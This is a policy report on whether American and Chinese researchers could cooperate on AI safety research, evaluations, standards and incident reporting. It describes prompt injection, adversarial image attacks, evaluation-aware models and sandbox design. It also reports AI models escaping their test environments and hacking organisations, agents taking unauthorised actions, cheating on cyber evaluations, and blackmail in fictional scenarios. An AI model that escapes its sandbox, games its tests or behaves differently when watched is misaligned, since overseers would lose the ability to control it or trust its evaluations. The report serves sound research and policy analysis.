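Their reasoning is strongest for work on power-seeking, which is hard to turn into a weapon. The other two topics have clearer military uses. A method for detecting hazardous behaviour could also tell a drone's operator when to take over. The PLA wants to control swarms of drones, so research on how AI systems interact could interest it even if it makes no single system more capable.

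### Which safety tests track general ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how closely safety and capability are related. Its title refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most, and they used this to give each model a single capability score. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

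*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* is 0.8, or 80%. A value near zero means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

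| Safety test | What a better score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to another model's | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Its stated confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
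| TAP jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Results for chat models from Ren and colleagues. The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one knowledge test.*

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, the two tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly measured capability, as did about half of all the safety tests. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which tests would mostly measure capability, and argued that researchers should measure the correlation instead of relying on intuition. They didn't cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

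These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models included Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are several generations old, and later studies suggest that such correlations depend heavily on the choice of test, metric and models.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, which is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. The name of a safety benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what a joint project built around it would improve.

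The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which tests how well a model can judge whether records of AI agents at work are safe. With the usual metric, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly judged safe records to be safe, the correlation was 0.16. The usual metric is flawed, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

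Small samples were also misleading. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. Their larger sample still supports one of the older findings, that greater capability can come with worse behaviour. More capable models completed more simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

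### Why these correlations don't measure military value

A topic can have a low correlation with capability and still be risky to share, because an army may badly want something that general tests don't measure.

Calibration is a good example. Suppose a system labels objects at sea and gives a confidence level for each label. If it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, a commander can decide how much confidence to require before acting. An equally accurate system with unreliable confidence levels is much less useful. Ren and colleagues found only a weak link between calibration and accuracy, so calibration research looks like pure safety work on their measure, even though it would help the PLA decide whether to trust its AI.

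A low correlation between a safety property and general capability can be a reason for more caution about joint work on that property. If the property improves whenever models become more capable, the PLA can get it by waiting for the next good open-weight model, and a joint project adds little. Otherwise, someone has to do the research to improve it, so a joint project may add more.

A correlation with capability can also make safety work seem more useful to an army than it is. ETHICS scores rise with capability, but a joint project that helped models recognise everyday moral considerations would probably do little to strengthen an army. The correlation only shows that the same models tend to do well on both tests, perhaps because their developers used more computing power. Researchers can find out whether a safety method has a capability externality only by applying it to a model and comparing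 the model's performance before and after. Estimating the method's military value also requires knowing what an army would use it for.

### Fooling a camera

Robustness research shows that capability scores can be very misleading. A computer stores a picture as a grid of brightness values. An attacker who knows how a vision system works can calculate how a small change to each value would affect the system's error. The attacker then nudges every value in the direction that increases the error, and repeats the process. In the version Ren and colleagues used, no value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person would hardly notice the difference.

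The standard defence is to create such images during training and teach the system to label them correctly. Developers look for the settings *θ* that give the smallest average value of

max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), with every change in *δ* no larger than *ε*

where *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change, *ε* is the limit on that change, and *L* measures the system's error. In other words, they train the system against the worst small change they can find.

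The calculation is the same whatever the picture shows. A carmaker might use it so that a car still stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and a weapons engineer might use it so that a drone doesn't mistake a tank with a pattern painted on it for a lorry. The engineer would need military images, which the PLA can supply, but could reuse the method and probably much of the code.

Ren and colleagues also tested image systems. Success on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with general accuracy, so a military can expect to get that kind of robustness from ordinary progress in computer vision. Resistance to deliberate attacks had a correlation of −41.8%, so improving general models doesn't provide it. Research on this resistance would therefore look safer to share on a capability test, even though an army whose enemies want to fool its sensors has a strong reason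 to seek it.

An army would gain a limited amount from this kind of robustness research. A real enemy doesn't have to keep its changes to a system's input small and can use smoke, decoys or jamming. Training against faint noise may not help much with any of those, so an academic paper on the subject may do little to improve a missile.

Robustness in language models covers two problems with different military value. Jailbreak research aims to stop users from tricking a model into answering harmful requests. The PLA has little need for help with this, because its own staff are the users and it may not want the model to refuse them. The other problem is prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in the emails or websites that an AI agent reads. A military AI agent that read documents from an enemy's network would need protection from this.

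General progress doesn't reliably provide that protection. In Wang and colleagues' data, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 nano both scored about 50% on a hard science test, but Llama resisted 31% of prompt injections and GPT-4.1 nano resisted 94%, counting only valid outputs. If the developers of the more resistant model know what made it resistant, their method could greatly help a rival with an equally capable model.

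Researchers have to invent attacks to test their defences, so a partner learns the attacks as well as the defences. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) similarly warns that interpretability can help people make a model more robust but can also show attackers where it is weak. If the partners test an American company's model, the Chinese side may learn how to attack it. Chinese partners who offered their own model would face the same risk.

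### What interpretability researchers produce

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the methods. A typical project produces one or more of the following:

- **Features** are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a harmful request. Finding them is difficult because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
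- **Circuits** are explanations of how parts of the model work together. For example, an "induction head" looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. If a text has mentioned "Colonel Zhang", this helps the model write "Zhang" the next time it reaches "Colonel".
- **Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to read something from the activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the chance that a statement is false.
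- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, perhaps to make it more truthful.

Most of these products are specific to one model. A map of the features in one company's model won't control a drone, and may not even fit the company's next model. The techniques for making such maps are easier to reuse.

Chinese researchers already have many of those techniques. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey by a large team that includes researchers at Fudan University and the University of Hong Kong, explains how to use interpretability to improve a model's alignment, capability and efficiency. The survey presents better performance as one of the purposes of the work rather than a side effect.

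### When has interpretability improved a model?

Only a few cases are well documented. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that the field historically had little effect on AI capabilities, but lists some recent exceptions.

Interpretability research on induction heads helped inspire the language model design in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). Standard language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The *Hungry Hungry Hippos* design replaces much of this with a mechanism whose computation grows roughly as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the length. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, full attention takes about 100 times as much computation, and the replacement about 13 times as much. Guest and Williams cite a later design from the same line of research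 as evidence that safety-motivated interpretability seems to have helped models handle longer texts.

The US Army Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research helped fund *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. This suggests that military funders see some value in research on more efficient models, though it doesn't show that American forces use the design. RAND notes that such efficiency particularly helps developers short of computing power, including Chinese developers affected by American chip export controls.

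Another exception came from the "logit lens", a technique for reading a model's provisional prediction at each layer. If the prediction stops changing halfway through, the model can sometimes skip the remaining layers and save computing time.

A more recent example, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), comes largely from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers added a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a signal almost to zero, to the output of the attention mechanism. This consistently improved performance, though the size of the gain varied between versions. It also fixed a known problem where models pay far too much attention to the first few words of a text. The researchers tested the change at scale, on models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Their work shows that a Chinese company can use an understanding of a model's internals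 to improve its design without help from a foreign safety researcher. It isn't a case of safety research contributing to capability, because they were trying to build better models rather than safer ones.

The largest measured gain is in truthfulness. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to make fewer false claims. The researchers, from the American company Goodfire, proceeded in stages:

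1. One probe found factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimated whether each claim was false.
2. When a claim looked false, the model had to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Further probes scored the result, and the researchers used those scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The trained model was 58% less likely to make things up when the probes were still running alongside it. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model becoming more accurate. Another 13 points came from fixing false claims, and 35 came from inserting the fixes while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate. Scoring a correction with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as asking a larger model to check it with a web search.

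The model scored about the same on standard benchmarks as before, so on the usual measure the method had almost no capability externality. But an intelligence officer who used the model to summarise reports would notice a big difference. The PLA could also try the same approach with other goals, if it had examples to train the probes on. It wouldn't need a partner, because Goodfire published the method and anyone can download the model.

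### Open models and unreleased ones

For an interpretability project, the choice of model probably affects the risk more than the choice of technique. If the partners study a small or open-weight model, the Chinese side gains no new access to the model. It may learn a new method, but it would learn most of that from the published paper.

Researchers can't examine the activations of a leading company's unreleased model through an ordinary chat window, so the company would have to share the model's parameters or let its partners run experiments on its computers. Either arrangement could reveal how the company designed the model, and sharing the parameters would give the partners the model itself. The partners might also discover weaknesses the company hadn't fixed and gain scarce experience with very large models.

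Guest and Williams make a similar distinction in their advice on talks. They expect discussions of published research to have little effect on what a rival can build, and see more risk when participants describe problems in systems that aren't public.

Research limited to open models could miss the most worrying behaviour, which may appear first in the most capable systems. A method that works on a model the size of Gemma may also fail on a much larger one. This limitation matters less than it used to, because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. Many of those open models are Chinese, so American researchers may sometimes have as much to learn from a joint project as their partners do.

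It is also uncertain how much such projects would improve safety. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current techniques can catch the failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The risks they list for the field include false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding of a model, and malicious use of the techniques.

### Which projects are riskier?

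**Alignment** projects are low-risk when they use published training methods or study problems such as power-seeking. The risk is moderate if they study how groups of AI systems coordinate, particularly when the partner also works on drones. It is high if an American company would have to share the unpublished data and methods it uses to train its best models, because these could improve almost anything a rival built, whatever the partners intended.

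Choosing the right model does less to make **robustness** research safe, because the method itself is often what a military wants. Research on refusing harmful requests is low risk. General defences against deliberate attacks on image systems or AI agents should be rated moderate risk even if the partners plan to publish. The rating should be higher if they use radar or infrared data, test the defences on moving vehicles or keep the results private. A partner's military contracts for sensors should usually rule out joint work on these defences, though the same partner might be acceptable for a study of chatbot refusals.

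Joint work on **interpretability** is low risk when the partners study open-weight models, publish quickly and want to explain or detect bad behaviour. Interpretability research has led to a few known gains in efficiency, which justify some caution about projects that aim to redesign a model, but Chinese companies can already do such work themselves. Joint access to an unreleased frontier model is high risk, and only an unusually large safety benefit would justify it.

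## Which evaluations could rivals develop or run together?

American and Chinese researchers could safely work together on statistical methods for testing, multilingual test questions and general testing software. They could also compare ways of testing whether an AI system might escape human control, if each side kept some of its test scenarios private. They shouldn't share their best tests of whether a model can help with cyber attacks or biological or nuclear weapons, or the techniques they use to get the highest scores on those tests.

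| Kind of work, from least to most revealing | What each side would disclose | What a military could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of testing | Methods, most of them already published | Measure its own systems a little more accurately |
| Multilingual tests of refusals or false content | Questions and grading rules | Very little |
| Testing software | Code, but not the questions | Run its own tests more cheaply |
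| Tests for loss-of-control tendencies | Scenarios, and perhaps how its own models behaved | Check that an autonomous system obeys orders, or train a model to pass the test |
| Joint tests of released models | Results, and any techniques that raised the scores | Use the techniques on models it already has |
| Tests of cyber, biological or nuclear-related ability on unreleased models | Expert questions, access to the model, and how advanced the country's AI is | Train towards the test, learn from the questions, or copy or attack the model |

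### The statistics of testing

AI models often respond differently to the same task, so a few attempts can be misleading. For example, in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network. It succeeded once, while two closed models had succeeded six and seven times out of ten (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

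The gap between six successes and one could be due to chance. If two equally good models had seven successes between them in 20 attempts, the split would be at least that uneven about 6% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The two institutes had better evidence of a difference from the models' progress through the attack's 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

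Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So a tester who wants to be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one task in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests with no failures.

Rivals can discuss the mathematics of evaluation without disclosing anything about their models. They could also study how to detect contamination, where a model scores too well because the test questions were in its training data. Bucknall and colleagues think such foundational research is less likely to leak sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. The PLA could use this research to test its own systems, but it could find most of the same material in textbooks.

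Governments already cooperate on these methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance on best practice. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). China isn't a member, but Chinese researchers can read the guidance.

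### Shared questions in many languages

The network's second joint exercise is a good model for low-risk testing with Chinese partners, although no Chinese institution took part. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how nine government bodies tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They used 699 English questions about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model, which they translated into the other languages.

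Singapore's institute ran the tests, and a third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the languages then checked its judgements. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Mandarin, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that the AI judge was promising but still needed human supervision.

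Vij and colleagues also found that literal translation wasn't good enough. For example, an English name in a Mandarin question can make the test less realistic. Chinese researchers could write more natural questions in Mandarin, and American researchers could do so in English. Each side would have to disclose its questions and its standards for a good answer. The PLA would gain almost nothing from learning how a chatbot should refuse to help with tax evasion. The 251 questions that try to trick the model are a little more useful to an attacker, but Vij and colleagues adapted them from a public dataset and published their own versions.

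Tests for false content also have low military value, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest them as a subject rivals could work on without revealing secrets. Agreeing on what is false would be harder. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it reported that they gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In a later test, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese university could hardly help write a test that counted the Communist Party's positions as errors. Partners would do better to start with tests for fraud or invented medical facts.

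### How testers raise a model's score

Sharing testing software such as Britain's Inspect reveals little. But testing a model also requires giving it instructions and tools, which can greatly change its score.

Elicitation means using such techniques to get the best possible performance from a model during a test. Testers do this to learn the most a model could do for a determined attacker. If they prompt the model carelessly and it fails a task, they may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

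The best-known technique is to tell a model to "think step by step". A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. If it has to multiply 17 by 24 and reply immediately, it can easily get the answer wrong. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add those two numbers to get 408.

Bucknall and colleagues report that this instruction significantly improved performance on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now include it in their standing instructions. A technique for measuring a model's upper limit thus also made the model more useful. Anyone who learns such a new technique from a test can use it outside the test.

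There is no longer any point in hiding the instruction "think step by step", because the network's third exercise used it openly. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they told AI agents to think step by step, plan before using a tool, and reflect on what they had already done.

Sharing unpublished elicitation techniques for difficult military tasks would be riskier. If a joint project taught the PLA a better way to make a model search for software flaws, the PLA might be able to use it immediately on open-weight models, without training a new one. Elicitation research could therefore add more to the PLA's capabilities than many larger research projects would.

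Partners can reduce this risk by agreeing on a simple, published set of instructions and tools, but their results may then understate what the models can do. That matters little when testing whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud, but in a test of cyber attacks it could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Tests for loss of control

Tests for loss-of-control tendencies check whether a model disobeys instructions, gets around restrictions or tries to avoid being shut down. They are more promising for joint work between rivals than tests of cyber or biological skills, because neither country wants its AI systems to behave in these ways.

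Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges at a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October 2026. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested that the two countries discuss how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test systems that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which developers test models. Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side.

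Sandboxes have become an urgent problem. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, recounts in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that in August 2026 UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI and caused no known harm. Dong also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so people on both sides are interested in the problem.

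Researchers can study whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by giving it the same task in two settings. One has obvious signs of a test, such as a company with a silly name, and the other looks like real use. If the model breaks a rule 1% of the time in the first setting and 6% of the time in the second, an ordinary test would miss most of the problem.

To compare methods, each side would have to explain how it designs its test scenarios and how it detects whether a model has noticed it is being tested, but it wouldn't have to share the model. The PLA could use the methods to check whether an autonomous system stays within its orders, which might make commanders more willing to use it. A dishonest developer that knew exactly what a rival's tests looked like could also train its model to behave well only in those tests.

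Each country should therefore keep some scenarios to itself. This also makes those scenarios less likely to end up by accident in training data, where a model could learn to recognise them. Two laboratories could agree on how to build a realistic test, build different versions separately, and compare what they learn. They should be more careful about describing flaws in a sandbox they still use, because an attacker might exploit those flaws.

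*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), recommends a similarly modest arrangement in which the two countries exchange technical best practices without negotiating over them. Export controls, open-source policy and access to American models would be excluded from the discussions. At the October event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for now, partly because the two sides lack the data for such negotiations. Shared testing methods could eventually help to supply that data.

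### Joint tests of released models

The international network has run three joint testing exercises, which UK AISI dates to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Neither the United States, which belongs to the network, nor China is listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues tested AI agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as answer questions. For the part on fraud and leaks of private information, they collected 158 tasks, almost all from public datasets. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user wanted something harmless but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong. For example, an agent might have to post messages from a file and notice that one contained a password.

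The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to send money did no harm. Two AI judges and human reviewers read the record of each agent's actions and decided whether the agent had passed. Seah and colleagues cared more about improving these methods than about the scores. They had to decide, for instance, how much of a tool's code to translate for a test in another language.

A similar exercise with China would disclose little if it used public tasks and open-weight models. The cyber part, which UK AISI led, would be riskier to repeat with China because it could reveal how to get better performance from a model in a cyberattack.

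It isn't obvious which Chinese institution should take part. AI Frontiers points out that China's AI Safety and Development Association is more of a platform for talking to foreigners than a body that supervises AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need institutions that can evaluate models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. China does have people who can do the technical work. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Carnegie Endowment reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

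### American tests of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese models without China's help. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and a later evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models (CAISI 2026). CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in June, and tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain a month later.

Washington can learn a lot about Chinese AI from these tests while giving away very little. For example, they showed that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop cyber attacks. But testing without the developer's involvement has limits. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

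A lack of political direction has also slowed the work. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unused for months.

Published tests can help the PLA too. CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. That warning is useful to a Chinese military unit that wants to use DeepSeek, but also to ordinary companies, and CAISI evidently decided it was worth publishing.

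China has little reason to trust these results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk. Dong argues that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. She adds that a Chinese safety pledge does little to reassure Washington when nobody outside China has verified it.

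A joint test would therefore build trust more than it would provide new information. Each country could choose one of the other's open-weight models. Both countries could then run the same public questions on the two models and investigate any differences in their results. Neither would have to reveal a model or technique that the other couldn't already get. If they couldn't agree even on those results, trying anything more sensitive would be pointless.

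### Tests of dangerous abilities

A developer can use a good test of a dangerous ability to see whether its systems are getting closer to having that ability. Bucknall and colleagues worry that such a test could guide someone trying to build a dangerous system.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how this could work. It measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It records progress through several stages, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

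If a developer trained Kimi K3 to do better on the test but rewarded it only for complete attacks, the model would never earn a reward and would have nothing to learn from. If the developer rewarded each stage instead, the model could learn to cause a crash first and then build on that. A developer could also use the test without training on it, by making ten versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score.

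Anyone can already use ExploitBench in this way, so running it with a Chinese partner would add little. Private tests are more valuable, especially if they cover skills that public tests don't.

The questions can also contain secrets. To write a hard question about a weapon, an expert has to know which step usually goes wrong and how a competent person would handle it. A reader can learn from the question that the step matters, even without seeing the answer. The grading rules may be riskier to share, because they explain how to tell a good plan from a bad one. A cyber test modelled on a real network could reveal that network's weak points. The simulated network that UK AISI and CAISI used carries less of this risk, because experts invented it and deliberately made it possible to break into.

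Testing an unreleased model together adds the risks of giving a rival access to it, and the rival could also compromise the computers that run the test. American companies accept some of these risks with their own government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It seems very unlikely that they would offer the same access to a Chinese institution, or that Chinese companies would offer it to CAISI.

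The alternative is for each country to test its own models and tell the other what it found. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the official talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Officials could discuss which abilities to test, and how much evidence to require before release, without exchanging the test questions. But each government would have to trust the results the other reported.

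### Testing without seeing the model or the questions

In principle, a tester can examine a model without seeing its parameters, and without showing its developer the questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, tried this in a small pilot. The non-profit organisation OpenMined ran it with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The pilot worked like this:

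1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and UK AISI put test questions on another. Each also supplied a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the code for the test.
3. Both organisations checked the code and agreed on who would see the results.
4. An automatic check, called attestation, confirmed that the enclave would run exactly the software they had approved.
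5. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave in encrypted form. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the code.

This tested the procedure rather than a dangerous model. Anthropic used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of its own, and UK AISI used five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warn that larger tests could leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

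OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test of a much more advanced private model, in which neither side saw the other's secrets. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop such methods.

An enclave would still leave rivals with several problems, including whose hardware to trust. The pilot used Nvidia chips, and Nvidia and Microsoft confirmed that the enclave was genuine. Someone else could run the confirmation service, but a Chinese developer would still have to trust American hardware with its model. American developers would be just as reluctant to trust Chinese chips.

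The results can leak information too. A score from 0 to 41 reveals much less than the model's full answers, but a developer that could run the test repeatedly could still use the score as a target, so the partners would have to limit the number of attempts. Hidden questions also make it hard for a developer to tell whether a test is fair. The tester, in turn, needs a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the developer will release.

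## Are standards, incident reporting and verification safer ground?

Standards, incident reporting and verification are mostly safer ground. Partners who write standards or report incidents can leave out nearly everything a military would want. Those who design verification mechanisms can limit them to facts that both sides agreed to check. But a very detailed security standard, a report on an unfixed flaw, or a project that explains how advanced chips work could still help the PLA.

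### Writing down what everyone knows

Bucknall and colleagues argue that joint work on standards is unlikely to make AI more capable or reveal secrets, because people who write a standard mostly record what they already know. They think this work suits governments best when the standard specifies results rather than methods. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to cut off a model's internet access within a minute. An American company and a Chinese one could both accept that rule without explaining how their networks work.

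Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release and what they will do if it is. Under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 13 developers without a framework promised to publish one. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, joined those commitments, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Several leading Chinese developers have also signed voluntary safety commitments released by a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry also supervises the Seven Sons, but it gains nothing from these documents because they are public.

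American and Chinese experts could compare how these documents define an unacceptable risk and what a company should do when a model reaches it. They could agree, for example, that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can help a beginner carry out a serious cyber attack. They wouldn't have to share the test for this ability, which is the sensitive part.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from a Biden executive order that the Trump administration later rescinded. The study is therefore better evidence of what experts can agree on than of what either government wants now.

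Joint scientific reviews disclose even less. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report summarise existing research, so a Chinese contributor learns little beyond which problems foreign experts take most seriously. A review still gives governments a common set of facts and can guide research funding. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may press the writers to serve national interests.

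### Objections to shared standards

Standards can have military value. Chinese defence writers have complained that the PLA's own standards and testing practices aren't good enough, and a thorough standard for testing autonomous vehicles would help with that. However, the PLA can read a published standard whether or not Chinese experts helped to write it. Joint drafting adds only what people learn in the meetings, such as why the group rejected an alternative.

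A more common complaint is about trade, because countries and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own products. To prevent favouritism, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones under World Trade Organization rules. Bucknall and colleagues report that this lets Chinese actors justify imposing standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on foreign companies in China, even though Chinese actors largely pushed those standards through. They consider such misuse the exception, and think the most influential bodies still work well. If anything, the risk of favouritism is a reason for American experts to attend the meetings, since staying away would leave the drafting to others.

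Security standards need more care. Two countries could agree that only a few authorised employees may copy a model's parameters, and that an outside auditor should be able to confirm this. If they also described the alarms and hardware that protect the parameters, they would show a thief what to defeat. Countries have written joint standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own installations secret, so standards can leave out such details.

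A written agreement may also change nothing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their safety commitments, or published safety frameworks that contain no commitments. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025), a brief for the UN, cautions that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. Even so, in October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

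A standard that nobody checks could reassure the public without making anyone safer. But the parties have to define a standard before anyone can check it. For instance, they can't verify a limit on the computing power used in training until they agree whether to count failed attempts.

### When models left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* adds that Anthropic later found its models had compromised at least three other organisations, and that Google's Gemini also went beyond the intended scope of a safety test. Meta reported a similar breach.

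A Chinese model has shown the same problem. In August, the American security company Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its test environment and reached the internet. The model looked up answers on public websites and attacked nobody, but Frontier Security still concluded that it lacked the necessary safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

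These cases give both countries a reason to share information about incidents. Developers in both built models that ignored the limits of a test, and a model that reaches the internet can harm organisations anywhere. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that where a model was built reveals little about this problem.

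The two countries' AI industries also depend on each other more than their governments' language suggests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, the safeguards on leading American models hindered its analysis, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.

### What belongs in an incident report

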